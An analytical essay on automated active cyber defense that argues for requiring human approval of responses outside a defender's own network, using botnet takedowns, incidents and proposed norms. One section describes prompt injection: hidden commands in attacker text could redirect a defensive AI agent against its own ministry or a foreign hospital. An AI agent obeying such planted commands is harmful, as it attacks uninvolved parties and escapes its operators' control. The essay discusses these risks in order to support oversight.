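# Automated cyber defense beyond a state's own networks, and the case for human approval

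## What active cyber defense is and when it leaves the defender's network

Active cyber defense is technical action against a cyberattack or its source that goes beyond hardening and monitoring one's own systems. Encrypting files, installing updates and keeping logs don't count, because they protect against attackers in general. The term covers both blocking traffic from an address that is currently attacking and breaking into the attacker's server to wipe it, but the risks of these two acts differ greatly. Blocking traffic changes only the defender's own firewall, while wiping the server is an external response, meaning a defensive action that enters or changes someone else's computer without permission.

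Security software already takes many defensive steps without human approval. One proposal would continue to allow this on the defender's own network but require a named person to approve any response outside it beforehand. To apply such a rule, a defender has to know who owns the computers between the attacker and the victim, which usually belong to several owners.

### One intrusion, step by step

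Suppose an intelligence service wants documents from another country's foreign ministry. Its hackers start with home routers, many of them too old to receive updates. They use a known flaw to install their own program on thousands of these at once, without the households noticing. The routers now form a botnet, a set of hijacked devices that an attacker controls together. Next the hackers rent a virtual server from a hosting company in a third country as their command server, the computer from which an attacker sends orders to hijacked devices. They pass their traffic from router to router and out of one in a flat near the ministry, so that their login looks like an employee working from home. Inside the ministry they install malware on a few computers. The malware periodically contacts the command server for new orders, and the stolen documents leave by the same route.

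Most of this story matches *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), an advisory that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued in April with agencies from nine other countries. Hackers linked to China typically enter a network of hijacked devices through a rented server, then route their traffic through several of the devices and exit in the target's region. One such network, Raptor Train, which a Chinese company managed, infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024.

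Russian military intelligence has used hijacked routers too. The U.S. Justice Department said in *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* (2026) that the service's Unit 26165 used one set of them to tamper with the lookups that turn a website's name into a numerical address. At the peak in December 2025, the network company Lumen counted more than 18,000 addresses in at least 120 countries in contact with the group's servers. SecurityWeek reported that the main targets were government agencies, including foreign ministries.

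From inside the ministry, the attack appears to come from the flat down the road. Attribution means working out who is responsible for a cyber operation, and here the staff would have to trace the traffic back through machines owned by different people in different countries. Even a complete trace may not show who is responsible. NCSC-UK warns that several hacking groups may share one network, and that some networks also carry the browsing of legitimate customers. Lists of hostile addresses also go out of date quickly, because new devices join the network as owners patch or discard old ones.

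The router and the rented server are both third-party infrastructure, meaning computers owned by someone who is neither the attacker nor the victim. A response that follows the attack back towards its source therefore reaches a household's router and a hosting company's server before it reaches the intelligence service.

### Air defense as a model

*Active Cyber Defense* (Denning and Strawser, 2017) adapts the US military's definitions of active and passive air defense by replacing "air and missile" with "cyber". Under the adapted definitions, an active defense acts directly against a cyber threat to destroy it or make it less effective, and every other protective measure is passive. In air defense, shooting down a missile with a Patriot battery is active, while hiding aircraft with stealth technology is passive. A firewall rule that keeps an unused port closed is likewise passive, but the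 rule becomes part of an active defense when an intrusion prevention system detects hostile traffic and rewrites the rule to stop it.

Denning and Strawser deliberately define active defense broadly. They object to equating it with hack-back, in which the victim, or a private company acting for the victim, enters the attacker's systems. They exclude retaliation for a past attack, which they class as offense because it comes too late to stop the attack.

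Two cases show how their classification works. In April 2011, the FBI, the US Justice Department and a nonprofit, the Internet Systems Consortium, acted against Coreflood, a botnet of more than two million computers that harvested passwords and financial data. With a court's permission, the consortium replaced the criminals' command servers with its own. Whenever an infected computer connected for instructions, the new servers sent a command that stopped the malware. The malware restarted after each reboot, and the servers sent the command again.

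The other case comes from Georgia, where a hacker based in Russia had been stealing government documents for months. Officials deliberately let the hacker infect one of their computers and left an archive on it titled "Georgian-NATO Agreement", which contained a spying program. When the hacker downloaded and opened the archive, the program turned on the hacker's webcam, sent the pictures to the government and searched the hacker's files.

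Denning and Strawser sort such operations along four lines:

- **Scope.** Effects are internal if they stay within the organization's own network and external if they reach beyond it. Coreflood was mostly external. Georgia's defense was mostly internal, apart from the spyware.
- **Cooperation.** A defense is cooperative if the owner of the affected network knows and consents. The Coreflood stop order was noncooperative, since nobody had asked the owners of the infected machines, although a court had approved the operation.
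- **Type of effect.** A defense may share information about a threat, collect more of it, block hostile activity, or preempt further attacks by neutralizing their source.
- **Automation.** A defense is automatic if it needs no human intervention and manual if key steps do. Coreflood was both: people studied the malware, obtained the court order and swapped the servers, after which the stop commands went out automatically.

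In Denning and Strawser's scheme, external effects include more than external responses. Even sharing hostile addresses with another company counts as external, though it enters nobody's computer. For human approval, scope and cooperation matter most together, because the hard cases are those where a defender acts on someone else's machine without the owner's consent.

The airspace analogy works less well for geography. A state has authority over everything inside the single border of its airspace, but the ministry's network ends at its own firewall. Although the router in the flat is on national territory, the ministry does not own it, just as it does not own a router abroad.

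### From blocking to disabling

In order of intrusiveness, the ministry has roughly these options:

| Response | What the ministry does | First computer it touches that is not its own |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuses traffic from the router's address | None |
| Isolate | Cuts an infected computer off from the rest of its network | None |
| Deceive | Lures the hackers into a decoy system and records what they do | None, if the decoy only records |
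| Redirect traffic | Sends the malware's messages to a server of its own | None if it changes its own settings; a provider's equipment if it needs help upstream |
| Plant a beacon | Leaves a file that reports its location when someone opens it | Whichever machine opens the file |
| Enter the command server | Logs in or exploits a flaw to look around | The hosting company's server |
| Delete malware there | Removes the hackers' tools from that server | The same server, which it now alters |
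| Disable the attacker's machines | Wipes or crashes the computers behind the attack | The hackers' own computers, or a third party's if attribution is wrong |

A response can do damage outside the defender's network without entering anyone else's systems. Denning and Strawser give the example of network owners who agree to block an address that carries both legitimate and hostile traffic. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) describes an electricity grid whose defenses block or reroute traffic within milliseconds and disturb a neighbouring operator before anyone has warned it. A rule about entering other people's computers would not cover either case.

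With the beacon, the defender's code, or at least its effect, first reaches a machine the defender does not own. In the mildest form, the file loads a picture from the ministry's server, which reveals the address of the computer that opened it. Georgia's archive went much further by running a program that searched the hacker's files. Denning and Strawser call that a noncooperative counterstrike, but they add that the hacker was complicit, having broken in and taken the bait. That is a fair point about blame, but the program still ran on a computer the defender did not own. Stolen files also get passed on, so the person who opens one may be using a machine that belongs to another victim.

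Entering the command server increases the risk even if the ministry only means to look. An attempt to install surveillance code in a core router of Syria's main internet provider may have cut off the country's internet in 2012, which Denning and Strawser cite as a warning about collecting intelligence. Deleting malware adds a further risk. In the Coreflood case, the US government left the malware on the infected machines, partly because removing it might have damaged them in unforeseen ways. Some computers run hospital life support or power grids, and a defender who sees only an IP address may not know which ones.

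### How a person takes part

There are three degrees of human involvement. With approval of each action, the software proposes a response and waits for a person to approve it. With supervision and a veto, the software acts unless a person stops it in time. With pre-authorization, a person permits a defined class of actions in advance, and the software takes them without further approval.

Waiting for human approval can let an attack progress even inside the defender's own network. Darktrace's *To be xor not to be* describes an attack on a customer that had set the company's defense tool to "human confirmation mode". The tool took no action on its own, and the infected device went on to download more malware. According to Darktrace, the tool in automatic mode would have blocked the device's outgoing connections for an hour and prevented those downloads. Darktrace sells the automatic mode,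 so it benefits from this comparison. Still, a mistaken block would have interrupted only one device's outgoing connections for an hour.

The usefulness of a veto depends on how much time the supervisor has to use it. If an action finishes within milliseconds, the supervisor learns of it afterwards, so the arrangement amounts to pre-authorization with a notification.

Denning and Strawser see merit in both human and automated decisions. A person can weigh the circumstances, which matters greatly when US fighter pilots intercept suspicious aircraft, because most of these aircraft turn out to be harmless. But if an attacker is about to make a power generator explode, an automatic block that works is morally better than a human decision that comes too late. They argue that defenders should not automate where doing so makes impermissible harm too likely, even if the defense then becomes useless.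 They conclude that many active defenses could run automatically because the effects of these defenses are predictable.

That premise holds better for some software than for others. Much automated defense uses scripts that tie a fixed response to a trigger, which Ko (2020) calls playbooks in *Cyber Autonomy*. For instance, a playbook might block any address that scans the network's ports. An official who pre-authorizes a playbook can read in advance exactly what it will do. An AI agent instead assesses the situation and chooses among several permitted responses, so the official approves a set of limits and learns afterwards which action the agent took. Yazdinejad and colleagues describe this as authority moving from the moment of action to the design of the system.

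In July 2026 they judged that fully agentic defense was still largely conceptual or at an early stage, and that most systems in use stayed within predefined rules. One system can also combine different degrees of human involvement. On an electricity grid, software may isolate part of the network by itself, while any change to the relays that protect the equipment needs a person's authorization.

Ko separates this kind of autonomy from hack-back, but the two are technically close. In 2016 the US defense research agency DARPA held a contest for machines that found and repaired flaws in their own software without human help, and the same machines also attacked their competitors.

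### The clocks of 2026

Speed is the main argument for leaving people out of cyber defense decisions. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first compromised computer to another on the same network. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) put the 2025 average for criminal groups at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) gives the average in CrowdStrike's 2018 report as almost two hours. In July 2026, one of Amazon's decoy systems recorded an AI agent carrying out a complete attack in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. Such agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, while a human at a keyboard issues dozens.

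*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google has since found an attack framework that exploits already patched flaws with no human input. Some automated attacks take hours rather than minutes. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an intrusion into a company that took about ten hours even though AI agents did the tactical work.

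Defenders are often much slower. In September 2026, AI agents broke into the helpdesk system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer group that reports software flaws. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure* that the attackers gained full control of the system within seconds. DIVD put its average time to detect at 19 minutes. Columbus reported that it then took DIVD 19 hours to mount a first response and nine more to contain the attack. Detection may have taken longer than 19 minutes, since Columbus dates the break-in to September 21 and Muncaster dates the first suspicion to September 24. DIVD's volunteers also had to assemble in person, which a ministry with a night shift would not have to do.

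Those 28 hours went into work on DIVD's own systems. The consultant Tim Burke, whom Muncaster interviewed, recommends isolating affected machines, restricting accounts and blocking connections within the first hour, and deciding in advance who has the authority to do it. Faster attacks strengthen the case for letting software take these steps on its own, but they do much less to justify automating external responses. Denning and Strawser point out that a defender can usually stop an attack by blocking packets, removing malware and fixing flaws, without entering the attacker's system. But the ministry cannot protect anyone else from behind its own firewall, and the attacker can still use the router in the flat against the next target.

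## The proposal: free to act at home, human approval abroad

Baldoni (2026) argues in *Fighting AI with AI* that governments should pre-authorize a few kinds of automatic response, such as blocking or rerouting traffic, cutting off infected machines and cancelling stolen logins, because attacks by AI agents leave defenders almost no time to react. By contrast, entering the infrastructure of an adversary or a third country would need government authorization. Baldoni, the first head of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, describes the goal as "operational freedom within predefined political limits". Companies that host AI agents could similarly take narrow, reversible steps on systems they control, such as suspending an agent that misbehaves, and public authorities would take over if containment required more.

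This wording would allow a government to authorize a whole class of foreign operations in January and let software carry them out all year without anyone reviewing any of them. A stricter version of the rule therefore requires a named person to approve each external response before it starts.

The other gap concerns borders. The hijacked router in the flat near the foreign ministry belongs neither to an adversary nor to a third country, so Baldoni's sentence doesn't cover it, although the household never gave permission. Conversely, a ministry's own data may be stored abroad. Baldoni mentions that Ukraine moved critical government data to commercial clouds outside the country in 2022. Ownership and permission are a better test than territory, even if a defender can't always tell who owns a system.

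### Other ways to limit automated defense

The most detailed norms for active cyber defense come from Sven Herpig, a researcher at a German think tank. Herpig (2023), in *Active Cyber Defense: Toward Operational Norms*, addresses governments that want to stop an ongoing attack, if necessary by breaking into computers. The nine norms are, in brief:

1. Respond to an attack, and don't retaliate for it.
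2. Act within your own jurisdiction first.
3. Set up laws and oversight, and explain operations afterwards.
4. Remember that what states do shapes international law.
5. Choose a competent agency and bind it to strict rules.
6. Study the adversary's systems.
7. Design, buy and test tools with care.
8. Aim narrowly and keep away from third parties.
9. Treat intrusion as a last resort.

Herpig counts everything under a state's jurisdiction as home, including the router in the flat. Herpig still requires a warrant before any intrusive measure, at home or abroad. Operations outside the jurisdiction also need approval from "the highest echelons of government", which in Australia means the defence minister.

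Herpig also ranks foreign territory, placing allied countries after home, preferably with their cooperation, and uninvolved countries last. Operations in the adversary's own territory are easier to justify, and Herpig calls their risk negligible if attribution is solid, the response is proportionate and the government communicates clearly. Baldoni applies the same requirement to adversaries and third countries. The ministry's attackers have placed their command server with a hosting company in an uninvolved country, the kind of territory Herpig ranks last.

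Herpig would restrict automation less than the strict rule does. Herpig argues that a state should automate only as far as it can keep responsible control, and should add safeguards as it automates more, including a person who supervises but need not approve each action.

Adams, Aitel and colleagues (2021), in *Responsible Cyber Offense*, propose six norms for states that hack other states, whether to spy or to cause damage. In one norm, headed "Constrain Automation", they ask for boundaries on where self-spreading malware can go, a kill switch that the operator can use at any time, and checks that the malware makes on its surroundings before it acts. They consider a smarter worm safer in almost all cases. The norms also call for political authorization, oversight and logs that reviewers can read after an operation, but they allow a worm to find its own way through foreign networks between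 authorization and review, without human approval of each step.

A critique from DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant, infected more than 100,000 computers worldwide. Herpig cites it as an example of extensive testing before use and, in *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), as an example of lost control. DGAP also notes that limits on automation are hard to define. Malware in a network with no outside connection has to act without its operators, and less automation may make it less effective.

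Both objections apply more to limits built into the malware than to human approval before release. A person can still decide whether to release a worm that nobody will be able to control afterward, and Stuxnet shows how much that person needs to know.

Yazdinejad and colleagues put the line somewhere else again. Each operator would write down an "autonomy envelope", which lists the actions software may take alone, the equipment it may never alter, how long it may act without renewal, and what it should do if its sensors fail. Software would have to turn to a person whenever any one of four conditions holds:

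t > T, or confidence < τC, or risk > τR, or externality > τX

Here t is the time elapsed and T its limit, confidence is how sure the system is that it has identified an attack, risk is the damage its action might do, and externality is the effect on anyone outside. Operators and regulators would set each threshold τ. If the system crosses one, it must request authorization or fall back to a safe mode with fewer powers.

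This approach catches harm that a rule about entry misses, such as a power grid disturbing its neighbour without touching the neighbour's computers. It is also harder to apply, because software can check whether it is about to log in to someone else's machine but has to estimate what a block will do to other people. Even the proposal's own lists conflict on deception, which appears both as an action that software may take alone and as a trigger for calling a person.

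### Why the defender's own network is different

The case for treating the two sides of the firewall differently rests on several reasons, and they don't all support the same remedy.

A ministry can consent to its own software's mistakes on its own networks, but neither the ministry nor the official who approves a response can consent for a family whose router hackers have hijacked. The need for consent is therefore a reason to ask the router's owner. The official's approval adds accountability, which gets harder to establish as agents multiply. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where about 17,000 people were behind more than 1.5 million agent accounts.

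A stronger reason is that the ministry knows its own network better than anyone else's. It has an inventory of its computers, knows which ones matter, and can rehearse a response on a copy. Outside its network, it sees only an address. Herpig wants states to test their tools on systems as close to identical to the target as possible, but admits that this is difficult for botnets, which contain many kinds of devices. Requiring approval doesn't supply the missing knowledge, and an official who has only the software's information will add little. Herpig therefore proposes a written impact assessment before every operation, including what would happen if the state did nothing. The official can then refuse an operation if the assessment is thin.

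Mistakes at home are also easier to undo. Software that wrongly isolates a computer can reconnect it, while a defender who deletes a file from a stranger's server has no backup to restore. This difference is one of degree, because designers can make reversible tools for use abroad too. Herpig mentions a three-stage Australian operation that began with a reversible prank (a "Rickroll") and ended with an irreversible effect.

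If the ministry's software locks out its own staff, the ministry loses working hours and has every reason to correct the settings. But if the software crashes a hosting company's server abroad, the company bears the loss, and the ministry may never hear about it.

Finally, other states see only an intruder, whatever its purpose. Adams and colleagues note that hackers often use the same techniques to enter a network whether they mean to spy or to destroy. Herpig adds that a response by an intelligence agency may look like espionage, and one by the military like preparation for a later attack. Human approval means that somebody in the government knows what happened and can explain it when the other government calls. This may matter for escalation, even though the other state's logs look the same.

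*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the US Army Cyber Institute, describes a weakness that is perhaps the best reason to require human approval, although the paper doesn't make that argument. Language models receive instructions and data as a single stream of text, so an attacker can hide commands in material that an agent reads. The paper cites a 2025 study in which researchers got past 12 published defenses against this trick, with success rates above 90 percent.

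A defensive agent reads text from attackers all day, in emails, log entries and malware. If the agent can act freely only at home, a command hidden in that text might make it cut off the ministry's own computers. If it can also act freely abroad, the attacker could use it to attack a hospital in another country, and the hospital would trace the attack to the ministry.

### A ten-minute intrusion

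Suppose the hackers use a stolen password to log in to the ministry through the router in the flat at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. In ten minutes they infect a computer, reach a file server and copy an archive to their command server abroad. The malware also infects the private laptop of a contractor connected from home. The ministry's software has eight possible responses.

| Minute | Possible response | Under the strict rule |
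|---|---|---|
| 1 | Revoke the stolen account's access | Software acts alone |
| 2 | Block the router's address | Software acts alone |
| 3 | Isolate the infected computer | Software acts alone |
| 4 | Redirect the malware's messages to a decoy inside the ministry | Software acts alone |
| 5 | Disconnect the visa database, which airlines and border posts consult all night | Software acts alone |
| 6 | Send the malware's own stop command to the contractor's laptop | A person must approve |
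| 8 | Log in to the command server and delete the stolen archive | A person must approve |
| 10 | Crash the command server | A person must approve |

The responses in the first four minutes would probably end the theft, and none of them needs a person.

The rule works badly for the visa database. The ministry owns the database, so software may disconnect it, but the harm falls on travellers stuck at airports in several countries. A person should make that decision, or the ministry should put the database on a list of systems that its software can't disconnect alone. Yazdinejad and colleagues' externality threshold would cover this case, provided that the software has data on who depends on the database.

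The rule is too strict for the contractor's laptop. The ministry has already identified the malware, the stop command does nothing permanent (assuming the malware returns at the next restart, as Coreflood did), and a delay gives the malware time to spread. But the software still needs a person's approval because the laptop isn't the ministry's. A sentence in the contract giving the contractor's consent in advance would solve this, because sending the command would no longer be an external response.

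The proposal gives the right result in the last two rows. At minute eight the ministry doesn't know who else uses the rented server or whether the hackers have already copied the archive elsewhere. At minute ten the theft is complete, and crashing the server would mostly destroy evidence.

### Would approval come too late?

Nobody can wake an official, explain a hijacked server and get a considered answer in ninety seconds. The approval rule is therefore a real disadvantage wherever an external response loses its value quickly. How often that happens depends on what the defender is trying to do.

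Deleting stolen files from the attacker's server loses most of its value within minutes, as soon as the hackers make another copy. Even after a fast deletion, the ministry can't know that no other copy exists. Copying evidence from the server might be worth doing for some hours, until the hackers wipe it. Removing malware from thousands of routers is usually still worthwhile days or weeks later, since the botnet will still be there. Herpig notes that intrusive operations take time to prepare anyway.

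Some attacks, such as commands that would wreck a generator, do their damage within seconds. The defender's best response is usually to cut its own connection. A flood of junk traffic is harder to handle because it can fill the line before it reaches the firewall. The internet provider can filter the flood further upstream, and if it cooperates, nobody has to break into anyone else's computers.

A fast worm is the hardest case because thousands of organizations may lose their data in the hour that a government spends deciding. A defender who knows how to disable the worm on infected machines could save many of them. Sometimes a defender can stop a worm without accessing anyone else's computer. In 2017 the security researcher Marcus Hutchins halted WannaCry, a worm that encrypted computers around the world, by registering a web address that the worm looked up before it ran. But few worms have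 a flaw that allows this.

When danger is imminent, Herpig would allow a state to act immediately and have a court or political body review the decision soon afterwards. The state wouldn't need a warrant first, but a human operator can still decide whether to go ahead, and a government could keep a duty officer on call with the authority to make that decision.

But a duty officer is useful only with enough time to think. Dotterrer and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI agents can sometimes respect the law of armed conflict without a person in the loop, and may even avoid mistakes that people make under stress. An officer with two minutes and a confident recommendation on the screen may simply agree. Treating silence or doubt as a refusal would be safer. The strict rule then amounts to a ban on nearly all external responses needed within minutes. Its supporters should say so openly,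 because much of the rule's effect comes from that ban.

Dotterrer and colleagues also worry that restrictive policies give an advantage to adversaries who accept more risk. That is a fair concern about defense as a whole, but it matters less for this proposal because the rule lets software handle the responses that most need machine speed.

### When the defender's own software does the damage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a routine update to the security software on its customers' Windows computers. The update made the software look for a 21st input value when the program supplied only 20. The software then read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't restart properly, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled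 thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

Each CrowdStrike customer had chosen to install the software and let it update itself, so the failure happened entirely "at home", with no attacker and no break-in to anyone's network. The failure weakens two of the arguments for free action there. The change was reversible in principle, but repairs took days in some places, and passengers and patients suffered along with the customers. It also shows that home networks are less separate than the rule implies, because a single fault at a shared supplier can hit thousands of organizations in the same hour.

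Human approval would probably not have prevented the CrowdStrike outage. CrowdStrike's checking program had passed the faulty file, so an official asked to approve the update would have had no reason to object. Testing the update on a small group of computers first would have exposed the fault, and CrowdStrike later promised to release such updates in stages.

Free action at home therefore needs limits, but mostly engineering ones. The autonomy envelope already has some of the right ones, such as time limits, forbidden equipment and a safe state to fall back on. I would add a cap on how many machines software may change before it checks that the first ones it changed still work.

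### What autonomous defense can do so far

The best public test of autonomous defense measured a related skill, finding and patching software flaws. In August 2025 DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, nine years after its first contest for machines that repair software. Seven teams entered AI systems that searched widely used open-source programs and wrote patches without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

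These results are impressive, but a system that repairs source code can test its patch before anyone installs it, while an agent facing a live intruder has to act with incomplete information on computers that people are using. Dotterrer and colleagues find that defensive agents face more fundamental technical barriers than offensive ones. Many defensive agents learn by trial and error in simulated networks, where they often receive complete information about every machine. An agent trained on one network can't easily move to another of a different size or layout, and adding a new defensive action can mean changing the agent's design. Agents' decisions are also hard to explain, which makes it difficult for a supervisor to know when to step in.

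Defenders have organizational problems as well. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) opens with a maxim from security researcher Halvar Flake that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker doesn't need permission to take a payroll server offline on payday, while a defender has to decide in advance who may do it.

There is some evidence that active defense still helps against AI attackers. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. It was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step intrusion, but it struggled to get into a hardened network with active defenses. Stronger models have since appeared.

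## Botnet removals and the question of where a state's own networks end

The strict rule lets software act without human approval on the defender's own systems. A ministry can list its systems from an inventory, but a state's own systems are harder to define. They might be only the computers the state owns, or every computer in the country, including the router in the flat near the ministry. Since 2011, US authorities have repeatedly changed software on private computers without asking the owners first, and the court records show how far they thought their authority reached.

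### From Coreflood to Gootloader

The operation against the Coreflood botnet in April 2011 began with a temporary restraining order from a federal court in Connecticut. The order allowed the government to send a stop command to the hundreds of thousands of infected computers in the United States, but not to any abroad. The Justice Department's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) explains that the FBI sorted the foreign addresses by country so that its attachés could pass them to the local police. Estonia seized several older command servers at the request of the United States.

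The FBI asked internet providers to notify infected customers. Owners could opt out of the stop command if they wanted "to keep Coreflood running on their computers", according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*. To remove the malware permanently, the FBI gave victims it could identify a consent form, and prosecutors told the court that they needed no order to uninstall Coreflood from a computer whose owner had signed. An FBI agent later testified that the government had uninstalled it from 19,000 computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the operation "an extremely sketchy action to take", Krebs on Security reported.

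Within ten days, the daily signals from infected computers had fallen by nearly 90 percent in the United States and by more than 75 percent abroad. The computers abroad had never received the stop command, so the decline there must have had another cause. Most likely, antivirus companies could finally recognize the malware once it had lost the servers that updated it. Seizing those servers, which changed nothing on the victims' computers, probably caused much of the decline.

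Ten years later, the FBI deleted files from servers without asking the owners for a signature. In early 2021, hackers broke into thousands of servers running Microsoft's Exchange email software and left web shells, small scripts that let the hackers come back. Many owners removed the scripts, but hundreds remained on US servers at the end of March. The Washington Times (2021) reported that on April 13, with approval from a magistrate in Houston, the FBI copied these web shells and then sent a command through each one that made the server delete it.

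The FBI had neither told the owners nor obtained their consent, as TechTarget noted in *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers*. Afterwards it emailed them or asked their internet providers to pass the message on. The Justice Department stressed that the operation had not fixed the flaw in Exchange or removed any other malware. An owner who missed the email could therefore still have hackers on the server, with one less sign of them now that the web shell was gone. The operation covered only servers in the United States.

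Hackers working for the Chinese government infected hundreds of old Cisco and NetGear routers in American homes and offices with malware called KV Botnet, and used the routers to hide while they broke into American infrastructure. An FBI agent set out the plan for removing the malware in the *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, and a magistrate judge in Houston approved it on December 6, 2023. Rule 41(b)(6)(B) lets a single judge approve a remote search of hacked computers in five or more court districts.

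The FBI first used the botnet's own commands to make infected routers report their addresses and the addresses of the machines controlling them. It then ordered the US routers to delete the malware, blocked their traffic with the rest of the botnet and shut down the hackers' private connection. Owners could undo the protective changes by restarting the router, but this left it open to reinfection. The FBI had tested the deletion on every type of Cisco and NetGear router it had found in the botnet.

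The agent argued that the owners' innocence made no legal difference because US courts have long allowed searches of property belonging to people who are not under suspicion. The FBI asked to delay notifying the owners for up to 60 days to avoid warning the hackers. It then notified the owners directly or through their internet providers, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, published at the end of January 2024.

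The deletion was limited to routers in the United States, but the FBI may have searched for infected routers abroad. In a second affidavit, it described the first command, the search query, as effective on infected routers "worldwide". Such a query changes almost nothing, but it makes someone else's router carry out a command. If the FBI sent it to routers abroad, that was an external response, though a very mild one.

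The cleanup of PlugX, another tool of hackers paid by the Chinese government, was international. Courthouse News reported that Sekoia, a French security company, found the hackers' command server in September 2023 and that French police controlled it by July 2024. The French police and the FBI then used a command built into PlugX that made it delete its files, stop running and delete itself. The Justice Department said the operation cleaned about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. A federal court in Pennsylvania issued nine warrants for the U.S. removals, the first in August 2024, and the French led the removals elsewhere.

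The FBI again told nobody beforehand. It sent notices through internet providers when it announced the operation in January 2025, so someone whose computer it cleaned in August may have waited five months to hear about it. Herpig suggests notifying owners within 90 days of an operation's end, but that can still mean a long wait if the operation lasts for months.

At least two such operations have taken place in 2026. In April the U.S. Justice Department announced Operation Masquerade, which targeted routers that Russia's Unit 26165 had used to tamper with address lookups. With a court's permission, the FBI sent commands to TP-Link routers in more than 23 states. The commands collected evidence, restored the correct lookup settings and closed the hackers' way in. Owners can reverse the changes from the router's settings page, and internet providers are helping to notify them. Officials did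 not say how many routers they had changed, according to MeriTalk. The operation covered only the American part of the network.

In November, US authorities and foreign partners removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers, some of which hosted ordinary WordPress sites. The criminals behind it sold ransomware gangs access to infected computers. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) again cites court authorization. The nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation worked with internet providers and national response teams to find and notify the victims.

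### How much one approval covers

Judges approved each of these campaigns as a whole, and nobody approved the changes to individual machines. The FBI asked the Houston judge for permission to repeat its commands for 14 days, at any hour, on routers most of which it had not yet identified. In the Coreflood case, the stop commands went out automatically. This comes close to pre-authorization, but each judge approved particular commands against one piece of malware, and the permissions for the KV botnet and PlugX had end dates.

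The strict rule should allow an official to approve the whole operation as one response, as long as the approval names the malware, the commands, the kind of machine and the date permission ends. An official who had to approve action on each of several hundred identical routers would soon stop reading the requests. An operation that runs past that date needs a new decision, as with the nine PlugX warrants.

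None of these operations depended on machine speed either, and another day for approval would have made little difference. The FBI removed the web shells six weeks after Microsoft announced the break-ins. It asked for the KV warrant more than six months after governments publicly warned about the hackers, and almost a year passed between Sekoia's discovery and the first PlugX warrant.

The American authorities needed a court's permission even at home, so they did not treat private computers in the country as the state's own. They also treated the border as a limit on what an American judge could let them change. By contrast, in Operation Ladybird, their part in taking down the Emotet malware, German police used the malware's existing access to remove it from computers across the globe. Herpig notes that none of the governments concerned complained publicly. Their silence did not amount to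 permission, however, and a government that welcomes one removal may object to the next.

### A worm sent to remove a worm

In August 2003 an unknown programmer released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm, Blaster, from Windows computers. Welchia got in through the same flaw as Blaster, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. It then used the computer to search for other vulnerable ones, and these searches produced so much traffic that they clogged the networks Welchia was meant to help.

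Welchia's purpose was close to that of the FBI's commands, but the commands did not spread. If one had started crashing routers, the agents could have stopped sending it. Nobody could recall Welchia, because every computer it infected began spreading new copies.

Zheng, Lu and Xu (2015), in *Active Cyber Defense Dynamics Exhibiting Rich Phenomena*, built a mathematical model of a contest between malware and a defensive worm. Each computer is either clean or infected. Malware spreads from infected computers to clean neighbors, and the worm spreads from clean computers to infected neighbors, possibly over different connections. How quickly a computer changes state depends on the share of its neighbors that are clean.

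In one simulation of 2,000 computers, the defensive worm eventually cleaned every infected computer if more than half of the network was clean at the start, but the malware took over the whole network if less than half was. A defender might therefore have to clean some computers by hand before releasing the worm, or the release could achieve nothing.

In another simulation, Zheng and colleagues gradually increased the strength of the attack. At first the share of clean computers settled at about 70 percent. With a stronger attack it rose and fell in cycles, and with a still stronger one it became chaotic, with tiny differences at the start growing until nobody could predict the outcome. Cutting the links over which the malware spread, as many defenders would, also made the network chaotic once the researchers had removed more than 36 percent of them.

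The tipping point is easier to believe than the chaos. In both chaotic examples, the malware attacks a clean computer hardest when all or none of its neighbors are clean, and not at all when exactly half are. An attack when all the neighbors are clean contradicts Zheng and colleagues' condition that every attack must come from an infected computer. The equations can produce chaos, but that doesn't show that a real defensive worm would. The model also leaves out network traffic, which made Welchia harmful.

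Their advice is sound even if chaos never occurs. They want defensive worms to stay within networks under the defender's jurisdiction, as when a company cleans only its own network. The company would digitally sign its worm. Its computers would run only signed worms, and its firewall would stop the worms from leaving.

### Four lines and four hard cases

A company's jurisdiction in this sense ends at its firewall, but a state's could depend on who owns a computer, which country it is in, whose laws and courts can order changes to it, or whether the person responsible for it has agreed. The table shows whether software could act without human approval under each test.

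| Case | Ownership | Territory | Legal control | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government database in a foreign cloud | Unclear: the state owns the data and a company owns the server | No | Unclear: the laws of two countries may apply | Yes, within the state's own account |
| Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg | Yes | No | Yes, by treaty | Yes |
| Private hospital at home | No | Yes | Yes, if a law permits it | Only if the hospital has agreed |
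| Domestic router run by a foreign service | No | Yes | Yes, if a law permits it | Only if the household has agreed |

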